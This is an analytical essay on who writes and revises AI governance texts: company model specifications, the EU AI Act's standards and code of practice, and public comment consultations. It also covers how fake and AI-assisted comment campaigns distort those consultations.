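A promise to pause matters most once it has become hard to keep, which is also when a company's leaders have the strongest reason to withdraw it. A comment period could have given employees, customers and legislators time to test Anthropic's argument for withdrawing its promise before the company acted on it, though it could not have forced Anthropic to keep the promise. The argument depends partly on whether other developers would have matched a pause, or whether governments would have made them do so. Other developers and governments could have told Anthropic things about this that it didn't know.

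The three documents differ in how much the companies disclose about changes.

| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes or proposes changes | Anyone at OpenAI | Named authors at Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who approves them | A cross-departmental group that OpenAI hasn't named in its account | No approver set out in a published procedure | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
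| Outside input before publication | Feedback on earlier versions; a survey in 2025 | Invited experts | At least one invited reviewer in 2026 |
| Record of changes | Dated versions and a changelog | Published text, with no amendment procedure | Published versions and a record of differences |

### Arguments for and against company control

Companies have a good claim to make the final decision on their model behaviour documents because they are responsible for what their models do. If a model gives someone dangerous advice, the injured person may sue the company and a regulator may investigate it, but nobody would hold an anonymous commenter responsible. If outsiders could vote rules into the Model Spec, OpenAI might have to answer for harm caused by a rule it had opposed.

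A company can also change its document quickly. On 27 October 2025, 45 days after the previous revision, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a root-level section to discourage emotional reliance on the model. A 60-day comment period that opened on the day of the previous revision would not yet have closed.

Speed is a weaker argument for skipping comments altogether, though. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress better, more than three weeks before it published the new guidance. A company can therefore correct a model in an emergency and consult people on the permanent wording afterwards. Many changes aren't emergencies. Reorganising the Spec around five values, for example, could probably have waited another month.

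Employees also know things about a model that outsiders don't. A rule might allow a model to answer a sensitive question if the user has a legitimate purpose, but the rule will fail if the model can't reliably judge that purpose. OpenAI's reviewers considered this kind of problem when they assessed the proposals from the 2025 study. Companies can share some of what they know. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios for checking how closely its models follow the document. Outsiders who can see that a rule isn't working can better suggest a replacement.

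The main weakness of company control is that companies don't have to answer objections. A US agency must respond to significant comments on a binding rule, but someone who sends OpenAI a feedback form may never find out whether anyone read it. A California act that took effect in January 2026 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework for catastrophic risks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That duty covers documents like the Responsible Scaling Policy but not ordinary rules on model behaviour, and a company can meet it without replying to critics.

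The companies also have a commercial interest in these rules, because they can earn more if people use their models for longer and trust them with more tasks. OpenAI's 2025 Spec includes a rule that goes against this interest. A model must not pursue revenue for OpenAI, so if a user with simple needs and little money asks about upgrading, it should explain that the free plan may be enough. But the people who approve the Spec work for the company that would profit from weakening that rule.

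The same concern applies to the rule on side effects. Agents that stop less often to ask permission are more convenient, and probably easier to sell. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed the rule for this reason, but without a published explanation, critics have little basis for assessing the change.

OpenAI could deal with much of this without giving up the final decision. It could publish changes to root-level rules two weeks before adopting them, give a short reason for each, and reply to the main objections. Maintainers of open projects already receive public criticism of their drafts and still have the final say. This would take some staff time and cause a short delay, though OpenAI could exempt urgent safety fixes.

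## Standards by vote and a code by appointed chairs under the EU AI Act

No single AI company can write or change the texts that support the EU AI Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, left much of its technical detail to technical standards and a code of practice. National standards bodies vote on the standards, which cover high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, which covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, after consulting about a thousand participants. The experts finished ten weeks late. The first standard came out more than a year late, and the EU had postponed the duties it supports before the standard took legal effect.

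### What a company gains from each text

CEN or CENELEC writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means they are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, covers Article 17's requirement that providers of high-risk systems have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing, documenting and monitoring a product.

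The code of practice gives its signatories no presumption of conformity, and they can rely on it only until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. That may take a long time. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that its current request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC covers only high-risk systems.

### How a standard gets from a working group to a ballot

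CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its working groups write the drafts. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that, as of May 2025, participants included more than 300 experts from 24 countries, plus over 1,000 specialists in national mirror committees.

A national mirror committee follows JTC 21's work and advises its country's standards body. A German hospital that dislikes a draft, for example, has to persuade DIN, the German standards body. Under CEN's 2017 guidance note *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, each national body should collect the views of industry, public authorities and civil society and vote according to the balance of opinion. It should abstain if those groups can't agree or if nobody in the country knows the subject.

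When a draft seems ready, the committee's chair judges whether there is consensus. If consensus is in doubt, the national bodies can decide by majority, and the committee must record any sustained opposition. Under the CEN-CENELEC (2026) rules, the draft then goes to public enquiry for 12 weeks, or 16 if a national body asks for more time before the enquiry opens. National bodies collect comments during the enquiry and vote on the draft.

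The committee must decide what to do about each comment. If the vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes, it can publish the text without another vote. Otherwise, it normally prepares a final text for an eight-week formal vote. National bodies can approve, reject or abstain, but can't make their approval conditional on a change. After the vote, the committee can correct obvious editorial errors, and in exceptional cases the Technical Board can allow a limited technical change to avoid publishing a defective standard. The committee leaves all other comments for the next review.

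National bodies must then adopt the standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Even a country that voted against the standard usually has to adopt it, so losing a vote matters much more here than in a project whose users can ignore rules they dislike.

### How the votes count

CEN and CENELEC use different formulas, and the international bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), share a third. The international rules matter in Europe because CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard instead of writing their own. In the table, "P-members" are national bodies that have committed to participate actively in the committee's work.

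| | CEN | CENELEC | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in favour | At least 55% of votes cast | More than half of votes cast | At least two-thirds of P-members' votes |
| Second condition | Countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all countries voting | At least 71% of votes in favour after weighting by country | No more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative |
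| Abstentions | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Negative vote with no reason | Members must justify a negative vote, but the voting clauses don't exclude one without a reason | Same as CEN | Not counted unless the national body submits technical comments |
| Length of final vote | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |

Abstentions are not counted. In CEN, the abstaining country's population is also excluded from the total, so when a large country abstains, every other country's vote carries more weight.

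The rule on unexplained negative votes makes it harder for a country to block an international standard only because its industry would lose money. Under the current ISO/IEC directives (2026), if a national body votes no with comments that aren't clearly technical, a committee officer must contact it within two weeks. If they can't agree, the dispute goes to the technical management board. CEN relies more on persuasion. Its guidance note limits the grounds on which a national body should vote against a final text. If a vote that breaks this policy would cause a standard to fail, the committee's secretary asks the body to reconsider.

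When the Commission has requested a standard, as it has for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC each count the votes twice, first for all members and then for only the "Blue-type" members, which are broadly the national bodies of EU and EFTA countries. A draft that passes among Blue-type members is adopted even if it fails overall. If it passes overall but fails among Blue-type members, the Technical Board discusses it, and a weighted vote of Blue-type members settles any remaining disagreement. Members such as the UK and Turkey can therefore debate a standard that supports EU law but can't force its adoption.

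At the IETF, chairs can hold back a text because nobody has answered a sound objection. ISO and IEC committees also look for sustained opposition while a draft is in committee, and they must respond to every comment. But under their directives, sustained opposition doesn't apply to the national ballots, in which only the votes count, so an engineer with a decisive objection has to convince enough national bodies to vote no.

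### Why the AI standards were late

The Commission first requested standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. Slides for the Council of the EU later projected the first standards for the second half of 2026. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin that August, so companies might have had to comply before the standards explaining how to do so were available.

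The slides gave several reasons: the standards were complex and the first of their kind, reaching consensus took time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations are compatible, because a committee can have hundreds of members but only a few who can write a requirement precise enough for an auditor to check.

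JTC 21 also couldn't use an existing standard for Article 17. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems published in 2023, for this purpose because its concept of risk and its overall aim differed too much from the Act's. The Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and rights, while a management standard mostly helps an organisation pursue its own goals.

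About a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the other drafts in February 2025, about two months before the deadline. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Commission officials attend JTC 21 meetings as observers and can explain what the law requires, but they don't write the standards. An earlier full review might have saved time, since the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that doesn't satisfy the Act.

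### The October 2025 shortcut

ETUC reported that on 30 September 2025, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later, the boards adopted stronger measures so that the main standards would be available by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described these measures as exceptional and temporary.

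The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. The boards also decided that if the enquiry vote on a standard was positive and the committee skipped the formal vote, the committee would deal with the comments in the next version.

The leaders of several AI standards projects asked to restore the usual consensus process. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that they objected to handing the most delayed standards to "handpicked experts". Several committee members also warned that the measures could undermine consensus, according to *Speed vs Safety* (2025), an article by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see every draft and that the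 public enquiry remained open to everyone.

That reply is fairly convincing about the drafting group, since a few people can often write a coherent text faster than a large group can, and the others could still criticise it. It is less convincing about the comments. Normally, the committee has to consider each comment before publication, and it can skip the formal vote only if it has accepted no technical changes. Under the October measures, it could publish a standard with a fault that a commenter had already found.

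National bodies could prevent this by voting no. CEN's guidance already advises a body to vote yes at the enquiry only if it could accept the draft without its own technical comments. But a body that wants one serious correction to an otherwise good standard would have to choose between rejecting the whole text and waiting for the next version, and its vote alone might not change the result.

The best argument for the measures was that companies were due to comply from August 2026, so an imperfect standard that year could have been more useful to them than a better one in 2027. This argument became much weaker when the EU postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems by 16 months. JTC 21 could use some of that time to deal with enquiry comments on the remaining drafts before publishing them.

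### The first standard and the postponed duties

The enquiry on the quality management draft, prEN 18286, opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. The draft applied to providers of any size that put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they were based. A full 12 weeks would have run until 22 January 2026, but CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* gave 27 December as the last day for comments. National bodies probably closed their consultations earlier to leave time to sort the comments and agree on a vote. If so, a small company had about eight weeks to find the draft, read it and reply.

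CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirmed that it was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), gave no vote totals or number of comments, and didn't mention whether there had been a formal vote. Someone who commented through a national body would need to compare the draft with the published standard, or ask that body, to learn whether the committee had acted on the comment or left it for the next version.

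The Commission's request covers eight articles of the Act, and EN 18286 supports one of them. A 2026 fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. The published ones include reports and standards that give no presumption of conformity. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, and the first part of the trustworthiness standard, prEN 18229-1, were still in development.

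By then, EU legislators had postponed the high-risk duties. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators gave the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). They chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the other standards are late again.

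JTC 21 had no power to delay the law, but its missed deadlines helped persuade legislators to do so. As a result, a job applicant whom a biased system rejects in 2027 may have less protection.

### How the chairs wrote the code

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, consulted the public in the summer of 2024 and received nearly 430 submissions. It also appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. The appointees included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024.

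The chairs wrote the text. Participants could send written comments and speak at meetings, but they had no vote, and the chairs didn't need their consensus. The chairs published three drafts:

| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 days |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 days |

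The first draft drew about 350 written submissions. The three comment periods lasted 60 days in total, less than the 12-week enquiry on a European standard, and the period for the second draft included Christmas and New Year. But participants saw the text three times, so they could check whether the chairs had changed a passage and object again if not.

The final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than three months after comments closed on the third draft. The chairs didn't publish a fourth draft, so participants couldn't comment publicly on the last changes before they became final. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed on 1 August that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply the next day.

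### How discrimination moved through the drafts

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. Companies that sign it must assess certain risks for every such model, and participants disagreed strongly about which risks those should be.

In the first draft, the chairs listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; the use of models to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Discrimination was still on the list in the second draft. In the third, the chairs shortened the list of risks that companies had to consider to four: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could consider.

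Both sides could find support in the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. This favours a short list, because some risks, such as discrimination against job applicants, can also come from much weaker software. But the definition also covers serious effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and a widely used model could repeat one bias in millions of decisions.

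In late March 2025, while the third draft was open for comment, several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that the draft made assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, and argued that legislators had never intended this. Civil society groups made similar complaints.

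The final code is a compromise. Companies must always assess the same four risks as in the third draft. They must also follow a set process to identify other systemic risks from their model, and non-discrimination is among the subjects they have to consider. A company must assess and reduce the risk of discrimination like the others only if it concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of this kind.

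The critics therefore won a requirement to look for the risk, but not to assess it in every case. The timing is consistent with their objections having had an effect, but the chairs didn't publish a reply to each comment, so outsiders can't tell whether the letter, one of the written submissions or a discussion among the chairs led to the change.

The shorter list also depends on other parts of the Act to deal with discrimination. Recruitment software is a high-risk use, so its providers will have to manage bias under the rules that JTC 21's standards support. When the chairs finished the code, those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but they have since been postponed to December 2027. The delay weakened the case for leaving discrimination off the required list.

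### Who signed and who refused

About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts were harmful to innovation and that the copyright rules were overreach.

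AI companies could refuse to sign the code, which gave them influence that consumer groups and other participants lacked. The code is useful only if companies sign it, so the chairs had a reason to avoid wording that would drive most of them away. National standards bodies have comparable power because they vote on standards, but they are supposed to weigh the views of consumers and workers along with those of industry before voting.

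Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, whether or not they signed the code. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and independent external testing. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

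The code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model before release. Companies can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed the required assessment, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. If the Commission publishes the answers to the AI Office's requests, they could show how often companies rely on these exceptions.

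### Which process was faster and easier to follow

The code took a little over nine months from the opening meeting to the final text, while the first standard took more than three years from the Commission's original request to its adoption. The tasks were very different, so the difference in time can't be attributed only to using appointed chairs rather than a committee that votes.

JTC 21 had to write a set of related standards for products ranging from recruitment software to medical devices, and an auditor has to be able to check whether a company meets each requirement. The chairs wrote one document for a much smaller group of companies, only a few of which are covered by the safety chapter, and they could leave more to the companies' judgment. One code and one finished standard are too few to separate the effect of the decision rule from the effects of the subject, the deadline or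 the people involved.

Some of the time saved in writing the code has also gone into interpreting it. Commitment 8 requires companies to allocate responsibility for systemic risk among their staff and managers. More than a year after the final text, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) addressed how companies should interpret that commitment and included a detailed checklist for one part of it. It relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule. If the chairs had published their reasons for the wording, companies would have had more evidence of what it means.

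A standards committee has to decide what to do with each comment, but the public can't easily see those decisions because CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations. Their code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who said what. For the code of practice, anyone could download all three drafts and the final text for free and compare them, but there was no public record of how the chairs had answered each comment.

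Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about the secrecy of the standards process. It wanted the Commission to publish the minutes and working papers and to disclose who the experts worked for. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission had told the group that it couldn't release the minutes to the general public because of copyright and data protection. In its February 2026 reply, the Commission added that drafts aren't part of EU law until it cites the finished standard, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards.

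A right to see the final text of a standard once it becomes part of EU law comes too late to influence the wording, because the committee has already finished writing it. People can read a draft earlier, during the public enquiry, but the enquiry doesn't show which alternatives the working group rejected or why.

In November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she accepted that the Commission reviews the content of standards properly and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her finding concerned the Commission's conduct, so it didn't settle whether the committee's own practices are open enough.

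On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation that would cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four, increase transparency and make some standards free to read, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). The regulation would also allow more use of alternative technical specifications when standards aren't available. The Parliament and member states still have to consider the proposal.

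CEN and CENELEC could improve the public record by releasing the comments from each enquiry with the committee's decisions and reasons, leaving out the names of individual experts. They would not have to publish everything said at meetings, and the committee already has to make these decisions under its ordinary rules. The chairs of a future code could publish a shorter table of the main changes between drafts and allow a final week for comments on anything new in the last version. For the existing code, that extra week would have let critics examine the compromise on discrimination before companies had to decide whether to sign the code.

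## Who comments, and whether comments change the text

People who respond to an open call for comments on an AI governance specification are rarely representative of those the specification will affect. Individuals often send most of the comments, while organisations send most of the long, detailed ones. Researchers can count comments fairly well, but they have found it much harder to establish whether a comment changed the text.

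### Who responds to AI consultations

In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) listed every respondent to NTIA's 2024 request for comment on AI models with widely available weights, removed duplicates and grouped the remaining 326 by how they described themselves. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) then compared the result with consultations in Australia and Colombia.

| Consultation | Responses counted | Individuals | Companies and trade associations | Universities, research bodies and think tanks | Non-profit groups |
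|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: open model weights (2024) | 326 | 74% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Australia: responsible AI (2023) | 447 | 36% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Colombia: AI roadmap (2024) | 73 | 1% | 25%, including unions | 58% | 4% |

Some of the difference comes from the forms. Colombian officials asked commenters for their sector, so a professor writing in a private capacity probably counted as academia in Colombia but might have counted as an individual in the United States. The Australian figures leave out 63 confidential submissions.

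The White House's request for ideas for its 2025 AI Action Plan drew 10,068 responses, which the think tank IFP analysed using AI. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) attributes about 93% of them to individuals and 721 to organisations. Around 95% of the individuals' submissions concerned AI and copyright, and over 90% were extremely short. Individuals had raised similar worries in response to NTIA's 2023 request on AI accountability. The AI company Imbue used a language model to study about 1,200 of their comments, and its *The need for trust* reports that job loss and copyright came up much more often than discrimination or uncontrollable systems.

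Whether individuals or businesses are the largest group of commenters depends on which letters researchers count. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. They discarded more than 10,000 for being too short, about 80% of them from individuals, and also removed mass-campaign letters. Businesses were the largest group among the 2,664 that remained, with 27%, although individuals had sent most of the original comments.

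Technical drafts attract fewer individuals. Judging by the names in NIST's log for its 2024 plan on AI standards, five of the 38 letters came from private individuals and about 20 from companies and trade associations. Submissions were split more evenly between groups when a California working group published a draft report in March 2025 with an online feedback form. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), academia, business and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of the more than 60 submissions.

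How an agency advertises a request also affects who answers. NTIA's 2024 notice contained 52 questions and allowed 36 days for replies. Aaronson found two speeches in which the agency's head publicised the notice before the deadline. Both were to Washington policy organisations, and the second came only six days before comments closed. Aaronson acknowledged that NTIA may have done other outreach that she couldn't trace. OpenAI avoided this problem in its 2025 survey by recruiting participants, but it heard only from people it had chosen.

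### Who writes the EU's AI standards

Members of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, have more influence than ordinary commenters because they write the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which later complained to the Ombudsman, studied the committee's membership in *Bias baked in* (2025) and described it as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Over half the members represented companies or consultancies, according to Fabbri's news report on the study, *Big Tech's Influence on EU AI Standards Raises Concerns*.

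This is a campaign group's count, and outsiders can't easily check it. In a question reproduced in *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the group itself complained that no list of participants was available. Counting consultants with company staff may also overstate industry's share, since a consultant can work for a ministry or a charity. National standards bodies vote in the ballot, so a majority of committee seats isn't a majority of votes.

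But a company doesn't need a majority to shape the text if its engineers are the ones with time to write it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers for civil society groups, including the hours required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry voices. A charity with one technology specialist can write a four-page letter to NTIA, but it can't easily send that person to committee meetings for three years.

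### What happens between draft and final text

Researchers usually study commenters' influence by recording what they asked for and comparing the proposed text with the final one. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this for about 1,700 comments on 40 rules from four US agencies. They noted whether each commenter wanted more regulation or less, and whether the final rule had moved that way. They found that the rules tended to move towards what business commenters wanted, but found no similar effect for other groups. Most of these rules had attracted little public attention, so the result may not apply to more prominent ones.

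In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) looked more closely at the wording of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, splitting them into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report. They used language models to match about 70,000 comments to the obligations they were about, then checked which obligations the agency had revised.

The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, however, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance (odds ratio 1.54, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87, where 1 means no association). The gap could shrink like this if controversial rules both attract more comments and change more throughout.

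Two other results in the study make it doubtful that comments were the main cause of revisions. The EPA revised obligations about as often when someone had supported them (68%) as when someone had opposed them (62%). Commenters had also addressed only 684 of the 12,243 proposed obligations, while the agency revised more than 6,000. At least 89% of the revisions therefore concerned obligations that no matched comment had discussed. The true share may be lower, because Fan and Yao read only a sample of the attached files, where organisations often put their detailed arguments.

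*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reached a more encouraging conclusion from a much larger collection of 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies over ten years. The researchers used a language model to compare provisions that agencies changed or added with comments on the same points. Agencies directly adopted wording from 11% of the comments on changed provisions and 26% of those on new ones.

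Those percentages don't give a commenter's chance of success, because they exclude comments on provisions that stayed the same. Spangher and colleagues could link only about 18% of all comments to any reply from an agency. Even when agencies referred to comments, about two-thirds of those references came with no corresponding change to the rule, according to an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, cited by Fan and Yao.

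Studies of AI consultations have mostly compared the topics of the comments with those of the final text, which is a weaker test of influence. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to identify the main themes in the letters about the AI Action Plan and in the plan itself. They concluded that the plan mainly reflected private-sector concerns, such as security and development, and gave less space to individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. But President Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, before anyone commented, to strengthen American leadership in AI. A plan with that purpose would probably have resembled the companies' letters even if nobody had read them. In at least one area, faster permits for data centres, the plan went further than commenters had suggested, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

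Aaronson examined whether NTIA had acknowledged the comments on open model weights. Shortly before comments closed, the head of NTIA said in a speech that the agency had learned the importance of marginal risk. Aaronson found no other evidence that NTIA had used the feedback, and wrote that its final report barely referred to the comments. NTIA staff agreed to discuss the process with her and then cancelled. The final report did recommend judging marginal risk, however, so commenters may have influenced it without receiving much credit.

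The California working group summarised the comments it received by theme, without naming commenters, and explained how it had used them. This was manageable with about 60 submissions. NTIA received 326, but organisations wrote fewer than 90 of them.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

Comparing a comment letter with the final text can't show whether the letter caused a change. Suppose a company asks an agency to delete a paragraph and the final text omits it. Staff may already have decided to delete it, or another commenter may have persuaded them. The company's lobbyist may have persuaded them in a private conversation, with the letter sent only for the record. Or the company may have heard that the paragraph was being deleted and asked for its removal to claim the credit.

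The comparison can also miss influence. If commenters talk an agency out of weakening a safeguard, the safeguard stays as it was and a researcher records no change.

An unusual phrase shared by a comment and the revised text is better evidence of the comment's influence than a shared topic, because two writers seldom choose the same unusual phrase independently. But both may have copied it from another source. For example, when SIIA asked NIST for a marginal-risk approach, it was quoting NTIA.

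Agencies could make influence easier to trace by saving a dated copy of the draft, with any edits they already planned, before reading the comments. They could then record the reason for each later edit. This would show which changes came after the comments, though staff might still leave informal meetings with lobbyists out of the record.

An experiment would provide much better evidence. Suppose an agency receives 200 separate objections and must prepare a summary for the people revising the text. It could choose 100 at random for the summary and leave all 200 in the full file. If the drafters then made changes in response to 30 of the objections in the summary and 12 of the others, the difference of 18 would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of including those 100 objections in the summary.

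The experiment would measure the effect of attention, not whether the objections were right. An agency could run the experiment more easily on voluntary guidelines than on a binding rule, because with a binding rule it would still have to answer the significant comments left out of the summary. None of the studies described above randomised which comments officials saw, so their results are associations.

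### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

False comments came from both sides. Broadband companies funded a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million comments. The campaign hired marketing firms to find supporters, and several faked people's consent or reused names from older lists. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under made-up names.

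Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, studied the roughly 800,000 comments that weren't copies or form letters and found that 99.7% opposed repealing the net neutrality rules. The FCC repealed them anyway, by three votes to two, and said it hadn't relied on comments without substance. Its chairman had announced his plan for the repeal before the comment period began. The false comments wasted a great deal of effort and misused many people's names, but there is little reason to think they decided the result.

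Large comment counts still attract attention, and until recently anyone could create one without writing any comments. On Regulations.gov, the main US government site for comments, a person attaching a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad raised the total on one land-management proposal from 310 to over a million as a test, which they describe in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026). Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site stopped asking how many people a commenter represents on 4 September 2026.

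### Campaigns that use AI platforms

In June 2025, the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board usually receives fewer than ten public comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees. The board rejected the proposal seven to five, Canary Media reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

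Someone certainly organised the campaign, since a public affairs consultant took credit for it. It is less clear that AI wrote the letters. CiviClick's chief executive said it hadn't, but that clients were using the tool in other campaigns.

The evidence of false identities is also thin. The authority contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine, and only five replied, three of whom said they knew nothing about the emails. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The authority said it had too few replies to reach a conclusion.

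People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. One member who voted against the fees cited the cost of appliances, and local governments and business groups had also objected, so the board might have rejected the fees even without the emails. But the margin was only two votes, and supporters were understandably angry. In March 2026, California lawmakers called for an investigation, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, which had supported the fees.

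Ten San Francisco Bay Area residents also disowned messages sent in their names through another platform, Speak4, according to a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). Ohio officials received many apparently fake messages opposing renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). These campaigns concerned energy, but an AI consultation with 326 responses would be much easier to swamp with fake comments than the net neutrality one.

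### What countermeasures cost honest commenters

An agency can ask each sender to confirm a comment by clicking a link in an email. This would stop a campaign from using the names of people whose inboxes it doesn't control, and it takes an honest commenter only a minute. Stricter checks, such as requiring an identity document, would stop more fraud but also exclude more honest commenters. Of the 241 individuals who commented on open model weights, 81 were anonymous. Some of them gave only a profession, and Aaronson lists "employee of an AI company" as one example. That person may know why a safety rule won't work but be unable to say so under their own name.

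Agencies could reduce this drawback by verifying names privately and publishing comments without them, but they would have to explain the arrangement clearly. In 2019, GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies handled commenters' identities inconsistently and didn't explain their practices well. Identity checks also can't establish who wrote a letter, since a real person can submit one that a lobbying firm composed.

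Removing duplicates stops a campaign from gaining influence by submitting the same comment many times, but it also undercounts people who signed a form letter because they agreed with it. Agencies can limit this problem by recording how many people sent the letter. Fan and Yao found that about a third of the comments addressing particular EPA obligations were near-identical form letters. Counting each letter once didn't weaken the association between comments and revisions.

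Discarding very short comments is riskier. It makes sense for researchers studying citations, but an official looking for faults in a text could lose the most useful comment. A single sentence can point out that a reporting deadline starts before the developer can know about the incident.

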